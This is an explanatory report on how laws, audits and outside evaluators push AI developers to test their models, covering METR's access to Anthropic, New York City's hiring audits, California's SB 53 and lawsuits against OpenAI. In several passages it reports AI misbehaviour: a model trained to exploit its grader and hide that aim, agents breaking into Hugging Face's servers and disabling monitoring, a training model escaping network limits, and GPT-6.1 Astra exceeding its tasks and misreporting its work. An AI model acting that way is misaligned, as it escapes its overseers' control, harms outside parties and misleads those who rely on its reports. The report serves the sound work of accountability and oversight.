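A cheaper check is to ask what a developer decided before it saw the results. If the team wrote down in advance which result would stop the release, others can check whether it kept that commitment, whereas a threshold chosen afterwards may have been fitted to the score. Anthropic's researchers also recommend comparing AI graders with human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and recording how each test was set up so that others can repeat it. With those records, a second team could rerun a sample, as the engineers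 did in Gujarat.

### What inside access changes

In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams that did not know about the aim to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could exchange messages with the model as a customer would but had no access to its training data or weights, failed. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, but an outside evaluator with only a customer's access has good reason to ask for more.

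Anthropic has since given METR more than that, sharing a private version of its August risk report and extensive unpublished data for a study in the autumn of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the published report would have had trouble challenging Anthropic on that point.

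Deeper access can also produce firmer reassurance. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said such access had let it estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. METR also prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to checks on a single model at release. This is a reasonable objection to duties that begin only at release, since a developer's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before any customer does.

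Access still depends on the company's goodwill. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. It gave up any veto over their reports but can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones points out that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of examiners. A bank cannot end an official examination, but an AI company can decline to invite back a voluntary evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

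An earlier pilot partly addressed this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no company could block the industry-wide report. A company's refusal to take part would also have been conspicuous. But METR did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from an inspection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, because it could help competitors speed up their own AI development. The researchers had negotiated the right to disclose this. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Without that evidence, readers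 can't easily tell whether an evaluator was demanding or friendly.

Personal connections make that a practical concern. One co-author of METR's study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since begun requiring researchers in that position to withdraw. It said none of its employees had equity in Anthropic but acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The companies and their evaluators hire from the same small group of specialists, so banning all such connections would leave few people able to do the evaluations.

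A law could require developers to give a regulator the unredacted evidence in confidence and publish a redacted version. The regulator could then see what METR saw without revealing Anthropic's research methods to its rivals. Outside scientists would still have to trust the regulator's judgment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's unpublished chemical reports show the risk of letting only officials read the evidence.

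## How AI companies have behaved under these duties

New legal duties have led companies to publish more documents about their AI systems. It is harder to show that the duties changed which tests companies ran or which products they released, because companies rarely credit a law for such decisions and had other reasons to be careful. The longest record comes from New York City, which in 2023 became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms.

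### New York City's hiring audits

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

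In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for posted audits and notices to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The rules cover hiring software only if it largely replaces or outweighs human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no hiring software, uses it in a way the law does not cover, or is ignoring the law.

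Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 for each day it uses unaudited software, which could add up to more than $500,000 a year. But an employer that expects nobody to check risks more by publishing a ratio of 0.7, because rejected applicants could cite it in a discrimination suit.

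Employers had good reason to expect little enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

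The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More checking would probably produce more audits, but those audits may not be demanding. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to examine an algorithm and what evidence to collect. An employer may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the choice.

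Employers had little reason to publish such audits before the law, so the law probably led to most of the 18. But the students counted documents, so their study cannot show whether any employer fixed or dropped a biased tool.

### Frontier developers' frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, when no law required them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these documents against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted all its rivals' best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median score. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

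California's SB 53 led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish a second set of documents. Anthropic, which had endorsed the Act, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, separate from its existing safety policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's promise to explain material changes within 30 days follows the Act's wording almost exactly, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

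OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. By that description, the new document mostly adds process cost. But it also commits OpenAI to assess loss of human control, a risk the older framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. If OpenAI carried out that assessment, the law would have added a real investigation.

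#### Promises that change without notice

Because California mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer can reduce its legal duties by revising its promises. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks and traced 710 commitments. Companies did not clearly disclose 64% of the changes that mattered in their own accounts of the revisions, or 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as notice. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weaker commitments, compared with 52% of stronger ones.

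An AI model did the first round of coding. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually, and three repeat runs by the model largely agreed with one another. No other person coded the documents independently. Some of the revisions predate the Act, so the figures do not show that the Act caused companies to weaken their promises. A company may also delete a promise for legal reasons but still run the test.

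The Act requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework with a justification, but not to list the changes. Anthropic has published a list of changes to its compliance framework, which had gone through four versions by July 2026. But it removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

#### Europe

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must send each update of their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. xAI did not publicly explain any of its four revisions, so regulators may know more about those changes than the public does.

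Meta has published a safety framework without signing the Code, which suggests that publication does not depend on signing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements in Europe and elsewhere would affect companies' practices or actual harm. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August, so the threat of a fine can explain what they did before then only if they were anticipating that power.

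### Alleged breaches of California's Act

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that level and OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods.

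OpenAI clarified its rule just when the rule might have stopped a release. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets" (Fortune). A regulator would have trouble proving a violation when the developer wrote the rule and can plausibly explain what it meant.

The Midas Project's next complaint, about missing risk tiers, was easier to check. OpenAI's new framework promised to give each model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published evaluations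 of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, so the missing tiers do not prove that it skipped every test. But if the Midas Project is right about that framework, those evaluations did not cover loss of control.

If a court found a violation for each of the three releases, the Act would allow fines of at most $3m. That penalty is small, but the Act gave outsiders a written promise to compare with what OpenAI published.

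#### The Hugging Face hack

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers shows how little the Act covers. The Act generally requires developers to report unauthorised access or loss of control when this leads to injuries or damage (Fortune, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet this threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the Act and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

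OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, after the hack was already public. It later argued that the law should require more than reporting. A stricter law would also bind its competitors, so OpenAI's support for one does not show that it would take the same precautions voluntarily.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53.

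IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents he cites as one violation, the two named companies would owe $400,000 in total. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

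The suit also shows that a state can sue over careless testing without a new AI law. But the attorney general acted after a widely publicised hack. A duty to investigate would be more useful if it led regulators to a weak test environment before a model escaped from it.

### Releases that OpenAI stopped or changed

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than the previous model, including giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

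This is the clearest recent example of testing that changed a release, but Jain described a trade-off within the company's own standards and did not attribute the decision to a legal duty. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI struggled to preserve that persistence while keeping the model within its limits. Customers also have reason to avoid a model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI may have withheld it partly because it was a worse product.

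Legal pressure may still have contributed, because the state's investigation was under way and several lawsuits over ChatGPT were pending. A company might not mention its lawyers' advice when it announces a decision. But the Act itself would probably have allowed the release if OpenAI's framework did.

OpenAI had recently released GPT-6 Astra despite another worrying result. On 1 September it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework, and said this required stronger safeguards during development and before release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model that month. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore seems to have made different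 decisions about different kinds of misbehaviour, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it applied one consistent standard.

Critics had argued in July that OpenAI should have stopped earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the internal model involved in the Hugging Face hack appeared to meet the framework's definition of critical cybersecurity ability, and asked whether OpenAI planned to install the required safeguards before continuing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved, so withholding a model does not by itself remove the danger.

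OpenAI seems to have responded faster to an incident on 20 September than to one in July, when about 700 agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. In the September incident, a model in training exploited a gap in network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

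The incidents differed, so their lengths are an imperfect measure of improvement. No new California testing duty took effect between them, but the state opened its investigation, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a public embarrassment. The company therefore seems to have been reacting more to the hack and its consequences than to a duty to investigate before release.

### GPT-4o and the claim of shortened testing

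OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before a major Google event. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for some earlier ones. OpenAI said that more efficient methods, including automated tests, had shortened the process.

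Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, allege in their suit against OpenAI that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, which, if true, would be evidence of reasonable care.

A jury could find that one week was too short, but the length of testing is a poor measure of what the tests could detect. The Raines say the danger to Adam grew over months of conversation. A week of simulated long conversations might have revealed that danger, which months of single-question tests could have missed. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The Raines can cite that statement to argue that the company should have tested long conversations before launch. OpenAI can argue that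 it learned of the problem only through experience and then disclosed it.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties applied in May 2024, but ordinary negligence law did. If the Raines' account is correct, the inquiry standard did not prevent OpenAI from rushing its tests when a rival was about to make an announcement. A possible lawsuit years later may have mattered less to the company than losing the day's publicity.

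#### What courts have decided

An early ruling on similar claims came in a Florida case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence, and treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from its design. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had tested its chatbots adequately.

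The GPT-4o cases have been slower to reach that question. A California court is handling a group of them together. When the family of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, joined the group in October 2026, OpenAI had not yet answered their claims in court, according to IBTimes UK. That month the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026. The lawsuits may have encouraged the removal, but by then OpenAI also had newer models to offer. Without internal documents, outsiders can't tell how much fear of liability influenced the decision.

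### Records that help both sides

Even a developer's records of its precautions can help plaintiffs. The Raines allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both arguments depend on the company having monitored and stored his conversations. Those records gave OpenAI one of its defences, but they also gave the Raines evidence that the company had enough information to act.

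The Wan family uses OpenAI's published rules for its models in much the same way. The rules prohibit the models from reproducing copyrighted text even if a user asks, but place weaker limits on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI could have restricted advice about medication just as strictly. It would have been harder to accuse a company with no published rules of setting the wrong priorities.

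Bonta's complaint relies even more on OpenAI's own information. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The outlet notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and the company's later research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

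OpenAI points to its technical reports and independent reviews as evidence that it takes the problem seriously. Its spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. Another developer could conclude that keeping fewer records is safer, the perverse incentive Arlen and Wagner described.

Bonta also complains that OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the attacks, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). If those allegations are true, OpenAI's legal trouble comes partly from secrecy and not only from what it disclosed.

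A defendant's lack of information can still protect it. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it did not know of the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360). The widow of another victim anticipates this defence by alleging that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, according to the Hindustan Times. If a court accepts the second argument, OpenAI could be liable even if its systems detected nothing.

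Plaintiffs have reason to allege actual knowledge even when negligence would be enough, because proof of knowledge can increase what the defendant pays. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for reckless conduct. According to the Attorney General's announcement, the company disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. Internal warnings can prove both that a company investigated and that it ignored what it found.

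### Why else a developer might be careful

Voluntary commitments are the most obvious competing explanation, since companies wrote frameworks and ran safety tests before the laws took effect. But the laws may have made those practices harder to abandon. If competition would otherwise have led developers to cut testing in 2026, a law that kept testing steady would have had an effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss.

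Concern for its reputation and customers could explain why OpenAI responded to faults that users would notice, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports. That concern is a weaker explanation when the danger is mainly to strangers and nobody outside the company knows about it. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos models is harder to explain by immediate sales. The company may have cared enough about its reputation for safety, its staff's views or the harm itself to accept the cost.

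Employees can influence a developer's decisions directly, by objecting to a launch, or indirectly, by threatening to leave. Investors can also influence them. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public could improve its safety records because of the due-diligence rules in securities law, even if no AI statute required it.

These influences reinforce one another, but they predict different patterns that researchers could look for.

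| Possible cause | Pattern to expect | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to investigate | Developers add tests when the duty begins | Tests and staff time for each release, before and after |
| Fear of lawsuits | Changes follow court rulings on similar harms | Dates of legal advice, rulings and new safeguards |
| Reputation | Changes follow publicity, even where no law applies | Responses to publicised and unpublicised faults |
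| Customers | Developers fix faults that users notice before dangers to outsiders | Reasons for each delay, by who would be harmed |
| Staff pressure | Decisions change after internal objections | Confidential safety complaints and release decisions |
| Public listing | Controls improve as a share sale approaches | Changes in controls before and after listing |
| Voluntary commitments | Conduct stays the same when a duty begins | Earlier promises compared with the tests actually run |

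Comparing developers above and below California's $500m revenue threshold would give only weak evidence of the law's effect, because the largest companies also have more staff, more capable models and more to lose. New York's law will cover many of the same companies from January 2027, so it offers few new comparisons. If a developer withheld a model only in Europe, and did so for safety rather than privacy or copyright reasons, that would be better evidence that European law mattered.

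Records of internal release decisions would be the most informative data. A developer could report which tests led it to delay or change a model, and record who requested each test and whether it would have run the test without a legal duty. Developers might exaggerate the law's influence to please a regulator or understate it to argue for repeal, so their answers should be checked against emails and drafts written at the time. The lawsuits may reveal some of those documents, though mostly from releases that went wrong.
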